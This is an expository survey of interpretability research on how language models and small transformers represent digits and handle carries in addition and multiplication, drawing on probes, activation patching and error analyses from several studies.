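A table of every sum of two numbers up to 99 has 10,000 entries. A table for ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰, so a model can't memorise it and has to split long numbers into parts. Most of the evidence suggests that models work with decimal digits, largely one column at a time, and that most of their errors come from the carries between columns.

### Digits inside a number's state

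Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers and found that most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. If the model stored a sum as one quantity with a little noise, its wrong answers to a sum of 833 would usually be 832 or 834. With four to eight numbers to add, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and it was often not the last one. When Llama had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171, it was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens did and 92% when the hundreds did, so numbers that were close together were not noticeably harder to compare.

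The researchers then trained probes on the model's states for numbers up to 2,000, using one probe per digit position. Each probe predicted a digit's position on a circle of period 10, and the angle of that position was converted back into a digit. Together, the probes recovered all the digits of unseen numbers 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over the layers from layer 3 onwards. Probes for digits in other bases rarely exceeded 20%, though base 5 did better, and a single circle for the whole number worked less than 1% of the time. The result is more surprising for Llama, which reads 375 as a single token, than for Mistral, which reads it digit by digit.

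The probes don't prove that the model has a separate circle for each digit. For example, the numbers 30 to 39 occupy their own arc of the helix's period-100 circle, so a probe could read the tens digit from that circle.

Levy and Geva tested whether the digits affect the answer by giving Llama prompts such as "375+0=" and reversing the two directions of one probe at layer 3. This moves a digit halfway around its circle, so reversing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Shifting the number along a straight line instead gave the intended result less than 1% of the time. However, they also enlarged the reversed component by a factor of 19, the largest at which the model still answered with a number, so the result has the same weakness as Feucht and colleagues' experiment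 with enlarged circles.

### A circuit for each digit position

A model that stores digits separately could still add the numbers as wholes. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate processing of each digit position in the MLPs of four models. They gave each model 1,000 sums of three-digit numbers with no carries and scored every neuron on how well its activity distinguished the different additions at a given position. A neuron that responds alike to 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211 may help process the units, because all three sums have 7+1 there. The neurons that scored above a threshold for a position formed its candidate circuit.

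They tested the circuits with activation patching. If the model is solving 347+231 (578) and the units circuit's activity is replaced with its activity from 261+512 (773), only the last digit of the answer should change, giving 573. The table shows how often a patch produced the intended answer in 200 pairs of sums that differed in the second number.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
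| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

All three models write a three-digit answer as one token, so the separation between digits comes from the network, not the tokenizer, but it is only partial. When the researchers patched the units circuit in Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability, and the intended answer, with only the units digit taken from the other sum, gained 31. Another 11 points went to the answer with both the tens and units digits from the other sum, and about 30 went to answers that matched no combination of the two sums' digits. The circuits are also large, together containing about 60% of the neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B. The researchers reported results for whichever threshold worked best.

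These circuits may contain some of the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues described. In a small sample, Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit and one for even answers in the units circuit. A rule about the answer's size can also be a rule about its first digit, since every number from 900 to 999 starts with 9.

Other parts of the model seem to handle carries. The researchers patched the units circuit of 347+231 with activity from 347+415, where 7+5 carries a 1. If the circuit also handled the carry, the answer would change from 578 to 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the patch changed the units digit without adding the carry. The same happened with carries from the tens to the hundreds. This evidence is limited because the researchers had chosen the neurons using sums without carries, so neurons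 that signal a carry were unlikely to be included.

### A small transformer trained only to add

Carries are easier to understand in a network that only adds. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. The training data covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so the model could not have memorised the answers to the rest.

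The network writes the answer from left to right and computes each digit one step before it is due. Let $r_i$ be the raw sum of column $i$, that is, its digits added together without any carry, with the units as column 0. According to Quirke and Barez, the network computes the middle digits of the answer as

$$s_i = (r_i + C_i) \bmod 10, \qquad C_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_{i-1} \ge 10, \\ 1 & \text{if } r_{i-1} = 9 \text{ and } r_{i-2} \ge 10, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

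One head supplies the last digit of $r_i$. A second determines whether the column to its right sums to less than 9, exactly 9 or more than 9. A third checks whether the next column produces a carry. Their outputs can combine in 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 ways, and the MLP looks up the digit for each combination.

Ablations support much of this account. Quirke and Barez removed the network's state at one position at a time. Its error measure stayed at 0.07 for positions before the = sign but rose to between 0.32 and 1.18 for the next six. Removing all the heads at one of those six steps mostly caused errors in a single digit of the answer. For sums without carries, removing the head that adds the current column raised the error from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08. The researchers did not test the 60-entry lookup experimentally and could not work out the somewhat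 different method the network uses for the first two digits.

The formula predicts a rare failure, which the researchers then found. The network correctly adds 45+55, where the units carry into a column that sums to 9. In 445+555, the carry has to pass through two such columns. The network computes the thousands digit from only the hundreds and tens, which each sum to 9, so it misses the carry from the units that should make the answer 1000. With random digits, two neighbouring columns both sum to 9 only about once in a hundred sums, so the network can be right nearly all the time without handling this case.

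The network may not follow the formula exactly. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports that the one-layer model answers 555+446 with 0901 instead of 1001. The formula would give 0001, because it can pass a carry through one column whose digits sum to 9. A network that never passed a carry through such a column would write 0901.

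The follow-up also shows that small transformers can learn to handle long chains of carries. The researchers trained 46 networks, most with two or three layers, on sums and differences of numbers with 5 to 15 digits, and added extra examples of long chains. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. Their proposed algorithm gives each column one of three values: 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly does not, and U (uncertain) if it sums to 9. It combines neighbouring columns from the left by a simple rule:

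$$\text{combine}(X, Y) = \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } X = U, \\ X & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In 555+448, the columns give U, U and 1. The combined value is 1, so the answer, 1003, starts with a 1.

An automated search found the components this algorithm requires in all 27 accurate networks that could add. In one network for five-digit sums, the researchers kept only the 48 components on their map, out of 152, and replaced the others with average values. The network retained 94% of its accuracy. It retained 62% under a harsher replacement, and none when the researchers kept 48 random components instead. Networks can also divide the work by layer, rather than by pairs of columns. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that the first layer of small two-layer networks mostly adds the columns, while the second decides where a carry is needed and adds it. Kruthoff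 calls the evidence for the same division in three 7-billion-parameter language models only suggestive.

### Looking one digit ahead

General language models have been trained on far fewer long chains of carries, and evidence suggests they look only a short way ahead. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time. When these models were about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, linear probes read the units digit with at most 24% accuracy at any layer. The tens digit was noticeably easier to read. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B, with a large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that was prominent in only four layers, and no units circuit.

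The proposed rule is that a model estimates the carry into a column from the raw sum of the next column alone. If it adds $k$ numbers, the carry into that next column can be anything from 0 to $c_{\max} = \lfloor 9k/10 \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The model therefore has two candidates for the carry into column $i$,

$$\left\lfloor \frac{r_{i-1}}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{r_{i-1} + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

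and chooses one at random if they differ. In 147+293, the tens sum to 13, so both candidates are 1 and the first digit is certain to be 4. In 147+255, the tens sum to 9. The candidates are 0 and 1, and the rule writes 3 half the time, although 7+5 in the units makes the answer 402.

With two numbers, only a sum of exactly 9 leaves the carry open. The researchers wrote five sets of 100 sums to test this, and measured how often each model got the hundreds digit right:

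| Type of sum | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124 | 100% | 100% |
| Units carry, but the tens do not | 236+125 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens carry by themselves | 252+163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens sum to 9, units carry | 246+155 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens sum to 9, units do not carry | 256+142 | 71% | 86% |

The errors occur where the rule would produce them, but less often than it would. A model with no information about the units could not distinguish the last two types of sum. If it carried 60% of the time, it would get about 60% of one type and 40% of the other right, and at any other rate the two figures would still add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so both models must have some information about the units when they write the hundreds, even if a linear probe mostly fails to find it.

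The rule also predicts that accuracy on the first digit will fall as a model adds more numbers, because larger carries leave that digit uncertain in more sums. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and a model following the rule has to guess whenever the next column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. The table compares the prediction with the models' accuracy when the prompt contained no solved example.

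| Numbers added | Predicted | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 64.3% | 66.1% |

The models came closer to the predictions when the prompt included one solved sum. Baeumel and colleagues regard the predictions as an upper limit. They suspect that the models fall further below this limit when adding eight or more numbers because such sums are rare in their training data.

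The close match for two numbers is partly a coincidence. The researchers treated the 19 possible column sums as equally likely, which puts the chance of a 9 at about 5%, but 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9. If all digits are equally likely, the rule gets the first digit right only 95% of the time with two numbers, 90% with three and 85% with four. Gemma does better on two numbers, at 97.1%, which again suggests that it has more information than the rule allows.

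Llama 3 8B solved nearly all the three-digit sums, including those where the tens add up to 9, because it produces the whole answer as one token. The researchers then used six-digit sums, which it answers in two three-digit tokens, so it has to account for any carry into the first token before writing the second. It did well when the carry started in the column next to the first token. When the carry started one column further right, as in 111,382+111,634, its accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply. The failure depends on individual digits even though Llama reads and writes them three at a time.

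### The carry as a continuous quantity

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a model makes a slightly inaccurate estimate of everything to the right of the digit it is writing, rather than looking ahead a fixed number of digits. They gave 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model that writes numbers one digit at a time. They stopped each answer at its first mistake, so all the internal states they examined followed a correct beginning. Most of their detailed analysis concerns the last layer at the fifth digit of the answer.

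They define the carry potential of a column as

$$\Phi = \frac{r_{\text{next}}}{10} + \frac{r_{\text{next but one}}}{100} + \cdots,$$

where the $r$ values are the raw sums of the columns to its right. In 123+392+136, the hundreds have a raw sum of 1+3+1 = 5, the tens 14 and the units 11. The carry potential of the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit is 5+1 = 6, and the full answer is 651. The potential is also just the sum of the parts to the right, 23+92+36 = 151, divided by 100.

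To see how the model represents these quantities, the researchers plotted its states with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The states formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write, and within each cluster they separated by the true carry. For example, a 3 from a raw sum of 3 lay apart from a 3 from a raw sum of 2 and a carry of 1.

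States with the same last digit of the raw sum formed a path through neighbouring clusters. The researchers call this path an iso-raw-sum trajectory. For a raw sum of 1, it runs from the cluster for 1 (no carry) through the one for 2 (a carry of 1) to the one for 3 (a carry of 2). The carry potential increased smoothly along the path. Wrong answers lay mostly in the sparse stretches between clusters, and 93% of the errors at the fifth digit were off by one. On this account, when the model errs, it usually has the right raw sum but is at the wrong point on the path, which gives the wrong carry.

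A UMAP drawing can create patterns that are not in the data. t-SNE, a related method, gave a similar picture, but a simpler linear projection showed only the ten clusters. The researchers also measured distances in the original space of 2,560 dimensions. These distances changed with the carry potential as the drawing suggested, except for raw sums ending in 8 or 9, where a carry can change the digit from 9 to 0. The digits 9 and 0 are far apart in the last layer, but they are neighbours on the circles that Levy and Geva used.

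### Errors near whole numbers

Wen and colleagues then assume that the model's estimate of the potential contains random noise $\epsilon$ with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model rounds the noisy estimate down:

$$\hat{c} = \lfloor \Phi + \epsilon \rfloor.$$

If $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error} \mid \Phi) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

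where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term covers estimates that fall below the whole number under $\Phi$, and the second covers those that reach the one above it. Errors should be common near 1.0 and 2.0 and almost absent around 1.5, a shape the researchers compare to a bathtub.

The observed rate of off-by-one errors had this shape, and a noise level of $\sigma \approx 0.05$ fitted it best ($R^2 = 0.80$). The table shows what the formula gives at that noise level when the third number in 123+392+136 changes. These short sums are only an illustration, since the noise level comes from much longer ones.

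| Third number | Answer | Carry potential | Predicted chance of a wrong first digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | 651 | 1.51 | practically 0 |
| 175 | 690 | 1.90 | 2% |
| 180 | 695 | 1.95 | 16% |
| 184 | 699 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 185 | 700 | 2.00 | 50% |

With 184 as the third number, the correct carry is 1 and the first digit is 6. If noise raises the estimate from 1.99 to 2.01, the model carries 2 and writes 7. With 185, the correct carry is 2, but an estimate of 1.99 makes the model write 6 instead of 7.

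Wen and colleagues report a mistake by Qwen3-4B. Asked for 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401, it answered 1315289000060 instead of 1315288899060. The first six digits are right, but the seventh is 9 instead of 8. The raw sum in that column is 18, and the last six digits of the three numbers add up to 899,060. The carry potential was therefore about 0.90, and the model behaved as if it had passed 1. According to the formula, at a noise level of 0.05, a potential of 0.90 has only about a 2% chance of causing an error, but a model that writes many long answers will still make some errors.

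Adding more numbers made the estimate less precise. The fitted noise rose from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, the formula predicts errors in almost 5% of cases even when the potential is halfway between two whole numbers. The same curve fitted Qwen3-8B on three 12-digit numbers ($\sigma \approx 0.05$) and Gemma-3-4B on three ten-digit numbers ($\sigma \approx 0.07$), with an $R^2$ of at least about 0.7. It did not fit the first and last columns, where the carries follow different patterns.

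### The right digit behind a wrong answer

Probes could often read the correct digit from the same last-layer state that led the model to write a wrong one. Wen and colleagues trained several at the fifth digit:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| The last digit of the raw sum | 98.6% |
| The carry | 96.8% |
| The correct digit | 94.9% |
| The carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
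| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.4% |

The figure for the correct digit is inflated because it includes cases where the model was right and the probe only had to match its output. When the researchers used a more powerful probe to overwrite the model's output, it corrected 31.7% of the wrong digits, so the right digit was readable in many failures but not in most.

Their own correction method uses two probes, one for the last digit of the raw sum and one for the carry potential. Suppose these read 5 and 1.97. With a margin of 0.1 on either side, the carry could be 1 or 2, so the method accepts either 6 or 7. If the model writes any other digit, the method rounds 1.97 down to a carry of 1 and replaces the digit with 6. If the second probe reads 1.51 instead, only a carry of 1 is possible, and the method changes a 7 to a 6.

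This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%, and the share of fully correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. It corrected 30.5% of the wrong digits and left 98.1% of the right ones unchanged. Without the margin, it corrected more of the wrong digits (44.4%) but also made more of the right ones wrong, and overall accuracy reached only 87.3%. The gain was larger in Gemma-3-4B, from 72.9% to 86.0% with a margin of 0.05. Replacing the output with the prediction of the single probe for the correct digit did nearly as well in Qwen3-4B (89.1%) and slightly better in some respects in Qwen3-8B.

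A further experiment showed that the carry was the weaker part. With no margin, combining the raw-sum probe with the true carry gave 96.0% correct digits, while combining the true raw sum with the carry probe gave 90.5%.

The correction is better evidence that the information is readable than that the model uses it, although Wen and colleagues treat it as causal evidence for their account. The probes replace the model's answer from outside, so their success doesn't show that the model itself chooses a digit from the same two quantities. The probes also have two hidden layers and could do some of the arithmetic themselves.

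Their steering experiment does change the model's own state. They chose additions whose raw sum ended in 3 and moved the last-layer state along the line between the clusters for 4 and 5. Two correct answers well inside their clusters needed a shift of about 0.5 to change digit. Two wrong answers, with potentials of 1.96 and 2.00, needed only 0.1 and 0.3. This ordering fits the account, but moving along this line in the last layer changes the two digits' scores almost directly, so a state that gives only a slightly higher score to the wrong digit should need a smaller shift anyway.

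### Fixed lookahead or noisy estimate

Strict one-digit lookahead and the noisy estimate predict many of the same errors, because a raw sum of 9 in the next column usually puts the carry potential near a whole number. They differ on whether the columns after that affect the errors. In both 150+240 and 159+240, the tens digits sum to 9 and there is no carry. Under strict one-digit lookahead, a model would guess the hundreds digit in each case. Under the noisy estimate, the potentials are 0.90 and 0.99, so errors should be rare in the first sum and common in the second.

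The accuracies for sums like these support the continuous estimate. If the units are random and the noise is 0.05, the formula predicts about 76% accuracy on the hundreds digit when the tens sum to 9 and the units produce no carry, and 68% when they do. Mistral scored 71% and 77%, and Gemma 86% and 81%. The match is rough, and the noise level comes from a different model, but all six figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing. Looking one digit ahead may therefore be a good approximation to an estimate in which each further column counts for a tenth as much as the one before.

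Neither account yet describes a circuit. The lookahead rule is supported by accuracy and probes. The bathtub curve comes from the model's answers alone, so any mechanism with the same pattern of errors would fit it as well. Apart from the last-layer steering, the evidence that the model represents a continuous potential comes from probes, distances and UMAP plots. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the components that compute the potential. They found that the probes' accuracy rose abruptly at layer 24 and that the outputs of attention showed the sharpest gains, which suggests that attention gathers much of the carry information. The digit-position circuits have stronger causal support, but they do not include the carry.

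Training may determine how much noise remains. Wen and colleagues also examined two of the small addition networks that Quirke, Neo and Barez trained. The one that had not finished learning had the same paths between clusters and the same bathtub-shaped errors as Qwen. The fully trained one had more isolated clusters. A network could therefore pass through a stage of continuous, noisy carries before it learns to treat carries as whole numbers, and language models may stay at that stage because their training includes too few long sums.

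## Multiplication

Carries cause more trouble in multiplication than in addition. A sum of two numbers has two digits in each column and never carries more than 1. A product involves multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other, and its carries can have two digits. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers, with the units as digit 0. Each $a_i b_j$ is a partial product, and partial products with the same $i+j$ belong to the same column:

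$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad t_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor t_k/10 \rfloor.$$

Here $s_k$ is the raw sum of column $k$, $r_{k-1}$ is the carry into it (zero for the units), $t_k$ is the total and $c_k$ is the digit of the answer. For 36×59 = 2124, the columns are:

| Column | Partial products | Raw sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
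| Units | 6×9 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Tens | 3×9 + 6×5 | 57 | 5 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3×5 | 15 | 6 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The units digit of a product depends only on the units digits of the two numbers, and the rough size of the numbers often determines the first digit. The middle digits have no such shortcut. With two four-digit numbers, the thousands column has four partial products, and the carry into it depends on six more. For 9999×9999, that column totals 350 including the incoming carry, so 35 carries into the next column.

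Writing the units digit first, as some experiments do, doesn't remove the difficulty of multiplication. When a model adds two numbers, the digit it has just written shows whether that column received a carry, so it can work out the next carry from that column alone. When it multiplies, the written digit is only the last digit of the column's total. If a column's raw sum is 57 and the written digit is 2, the carry into it could have been 5, 15 or 25, and the model has to go back to the columns further right to determine which it was.

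### Small networks trained to multiply

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two transformers of the same design, with two layers and four attention heads per layer. They trained both from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, written with the units digit first. One network trained only on questions and answers. It got about 1% of the answers completely right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. A larger network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

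The researchers first trained the other network on examples that included written steps. For 12×34, the steps would give the partial products, 48 and 360, and their sum, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and answer remained. This network solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps.

To find out what the first network lacked, the researchers changed one input digit at a time and measured how the scores for each answer digit changed. In the successful network, each answer digit responded to the input digits it should depend on, but in the first network, the middle answer digits did not respond to some of theirs. Linear probes also recovered the column total $t_k$ much more accurately from the successful network.

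The network that Bai and colleagues studied appears to use earlier token positions as storage. In its first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number and adds information about that pair to the residual stream. When the network produces a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs it needs. For the hundreds digit, the position of $b_0$ holds the pair $a_2, b_0$, and the position of $b_2$ holds $a_1, b_1$ and $a_0, b_2$. The position of the answer's units digit holds two of the pairs needed for the carry. Bai and colleagues inferred this storage system from attention patterns averaged over 1,000 problems and did not disable heads to test it. In Llama-3-8B, by contrast, most of the calculation for short sums happens at the last position.

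They describe the stored items as partial products, but the first layer's attention heads don't multiply anything. If a head gives a share $\alpha$ of its attention to $a_i$ and the rest to $b_j$, its output is approximately

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j,$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the vectors it produces for the two digits. The possible outputs form a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one point from each of two sets. In a plot, they form a cluster for each value of one digit, and the points inside each cluster repeat the arrangement of the clusters. The output can identify the pair, but a later nonlinear step still has to turn 6 and 9 into 54. As with the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, the multiplication itself is the least understood step.

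The successful network represents digits with Fourier features of periods 10, 5 and 2. Plotted in three dimensions, its final states form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of the other. Each digit is directly across from the one that differs from it by 5. The Fourier features and a constant fit the final states with a median $R^2$ of 0.99. This is a lenient test, because fitting six coefficients to ten random values would give an average $R^2$ of more than 0.5. The unsuccessful network's final states show no obvious pattern.

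During ordinary training, the smaller network soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. Bai and colleagues concluded that it had settled on a partial solution that training could not improve. They tested this by adding a second objective, which trained two second-layer heads to predict the column totals:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(w_h^\top z_{h,k} - t_k\right)^2.$$

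Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong tokens, $z_{h,k}$ is the output of head $h$ when the network writes digit $k$, $w_h$ is a learned linear readout, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new objective. The two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing written intermediate steps. Two layers are therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers, and the difficulty is in learning to do it. But the new objective gives the network the correct intermediate results, so the experiment doesn't show whether the main obstacle is the distance between digits or the lack of feedback on the intermediate steps.

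### Changing the format

Ordinary training can also work if the digits have spaces between them. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million parameters on a million products of four-digit numbers, with the most significant digit first. With a space token between digits, three training runs reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy. The only run without spaces reached 1%. Spaces may help because the state at a space only has to predict the next digit, whereas without spaces the state at each digit has to represent that digit as well as predict the next one. Spaces also give the network more positions to compute in, and the researchers have not yet separated the two explanations.

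In the successful networks, the state at the space before a digit represents the carry as an angle on a ring. The researchers used activation patching on pairs of problems with different carries into the thousands column, 10 in one and 5 in the other, and nearly always the same raw sum in that column. In 84% of cases, replacing the state at the space before the thousands digit, after the fifth of six layers, produced the digit implied by the other carry. Because the raw sums matched, the patch could have transferred the column total instead of the carry alone. For the ten-thousands digit, the carry information first appeared at a neighbouring space and later moved to the digit's own space. The remaining errors were almost always off by one.

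Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the need to combine distant digits comes from how the numbers are laid out, not from multiplication. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. The network learned from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits without an error in the test samples. But the grid already contains every partial product, so the network only has to add them and handle the carries. It also repeats its update about as many times as the numbers have digits. A transformer that answers in one pass can't do that, so the difficulty Bai and colleagues found still applies to such a model.

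### Fine-tuned language models

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) further trained two pretrained models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two-digit multiplication, then tested them on the partial products of several multiplication methods. In the school method, a partial product is one whole number times one digit of the other, such as 36×9. Accuracy on these rose by 40.6 percentage points in Llama and 4.1 in Gemma. When the researchers instead trained the models on these partial products, accuracy on full multiplication fell by 3.7 points in Llama and 6.1 in Gemma. Training on the partial products of other methods didn't help either.

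Deng and colleagues conclude that the models don't calculate with partial products, but their evidence is indirect because they did not examine the models' internal states. Training on a partial product such as 36×9 gives a model no practice in adding such products together, and it can weaken other skills. Bai and colleagues trained a network by removing written steps, and their result also suggests that a transformer can learn to use partial products with the right training.

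They propose instead that models learn each position of the answer separately, starting with patterns that need the fewest input digits. In 48×39 = 1872, the 8 and 9 alone determine the final 2, while the 7 depends on 8×3, 4×9 and the carry from 8×9. Accuracy during training fits this account, approaching 100% at the first and last positions while remaining below 10% in the middle. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that transformers multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit also learn the two ends of the answer fastest.

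Deng and colleagues also trained the models to give two, four or eight times the product, which changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points. Asking for only the last digit of the product raised accuracy by 18.9 points in Gemma and 10.7 in Llama. They argue that difficulty depends more on how varied the possible answers are than on the arithmetic rule. The first result supports this, but the second is ambiguous because asking for only the last digit also removes most of the calculation.

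### General language models

Models without special training on multiplication show some of the same weaknesses. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked GPT-5.2 for answers without intermediate steps and found no errors for numbers up to 126. Its first error was on 127×82, where it got only the middle digit wrong, answering 10314 instead of 10414. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy for numbers up to 99 rose from 55.0% with 0.5 billion parameters to 98.6% with 72 billion, while the correlation between accuracy and how often the numbers appear in web text fell from 0.27 to 0.04. Sato takes this as a sign that larger models calculate more and memorise less. But the correlation could also have fallen because the largest model makes so few errors that its accuracy barely varies.

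In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five smaller models on 16,991 products. The bathtub curve that fits carry errors in addition did not fit Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit products. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit usually had the same parity as the correct one (92.7% of errors, against 44.4% expected by chance). The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B.

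Bolton and colleagues connect this pattern to Fourier features. The helix's period-2 circle alone can't explain it, because that circle depends only on the units digit. The model would need a separate code for the tens digit, or a circle of period 20. The study examined only Qwen's answers, so it can't show whether the model has either.

According to *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025), open models subtract less accurately than they add, particularly when the answer is negative. They often give the right number but leave out the minus sign, although probes suggest that their internal states contain it. There is less evidence about division. The main findings are the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B and the weaker helix results in GPT-J.

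### When a model writes its working

Writing out the steps splits a multiplication into smaller calculations, each with its own forward passes, so the model doesn't have to keep every intermediate result in its internal state. Satariyan and colleagues' small network reached 100% accuracy when it wrote out the steps. In Deng and colleagues' fine-tuned language models, accuracy rose from 73.1% without written steps to 86.3% with the three-step school method, and to 98.3% with an eight-step method that repeatedly doubles one number and adds the results needed.

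General models seem biased towards splitting a product into easier parts, such as 36×50 + 36×9, rather than using column multiplication or rounding. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that they predict the beginning of a solution better when it uses this method. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every answer right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers. These models can reason before they answer, so their scores don't show that they can multiply nine-digit numbers in a single pass.

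The quality of the written working also affects accuracy. Dalton (2026) found in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* that, for addition in Olmo-3-7B, working written by the final version of the model led to more correct answers than working written by earlier versions, even when an earlier version used the final version's working to give the answer.

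A model may still write the steps without using them. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, asked three general models to multiply two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and then their total. To test whether the total depended on the written numbers, they changed one partial product by up to 9 and checked whether the new total changed by exactly the same amount. They trained a probe on the results and used it to classify new problems:

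| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 34.7% | 76.3% | 62.9% |
| Written steps add up, and the total depends on them | 12.2% | 58.4% | 54.4% |
| Written steps add up, but the total does not depend on them | 7.9% | 23.6% | 15.8% |
| Total depends on the steps, but they do not add up | 26.2% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Neither | 53.7% | 10.2% | 23.8% |

In almost a quarter of Qwen's solutions, the written working looked sound, but the probe indicated that the total did not come from it. Hong and colleagues attribute these cases to the model recalling the answer directly. Their test can overestimate recall, though, because a model that used the altered number but added it incorrectly would also fail to produce the expected total. They then trained models with a reward for agreement between the written steps and the probe's result. In multiplication, this training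 changed how the models calculated, so that their totals depended more often on the partial products they had written.

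## The same machinery in other formats, tasks and models

A sum can appear in a table of measurements, a citation, a computer program or a question about the calendar, often without a plus sign. Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku and several Llama models suggest that the models solve many of these problems with the same components they use for 36+59=. How a model finds the numbers to add and what it does with the result vary more from problem to problem.

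### A lookup feature outside arithmetic

One of the features Haiku uses for 36+59 responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found that many passages of ordinary text that activate this feature contain no written sum, but there is often still a reason to expect a number ending in 5.

One passage is a table of astronomical measurements that lists when each period starts and ends. The earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one starts at minute 6, so it should end at about minute 45. Another passage is a table of monthly costs that rise by about $9,000 a month. The entry after $26,880 is $35,820, and its first two digits are the sum 26 + 9 = 35.

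The feature is also active in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, which is 1995 for volume 36. The citation doesn't include the journal's founding year, so Haiku has to recall it. The attribution graph for this citation contains five features that also appear in the graphs for plain sums. They combine with two groups of journal features, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in years ending in 0. The two groups seem to match the rough-size and last-digit pathways of the circuit for 36+59.

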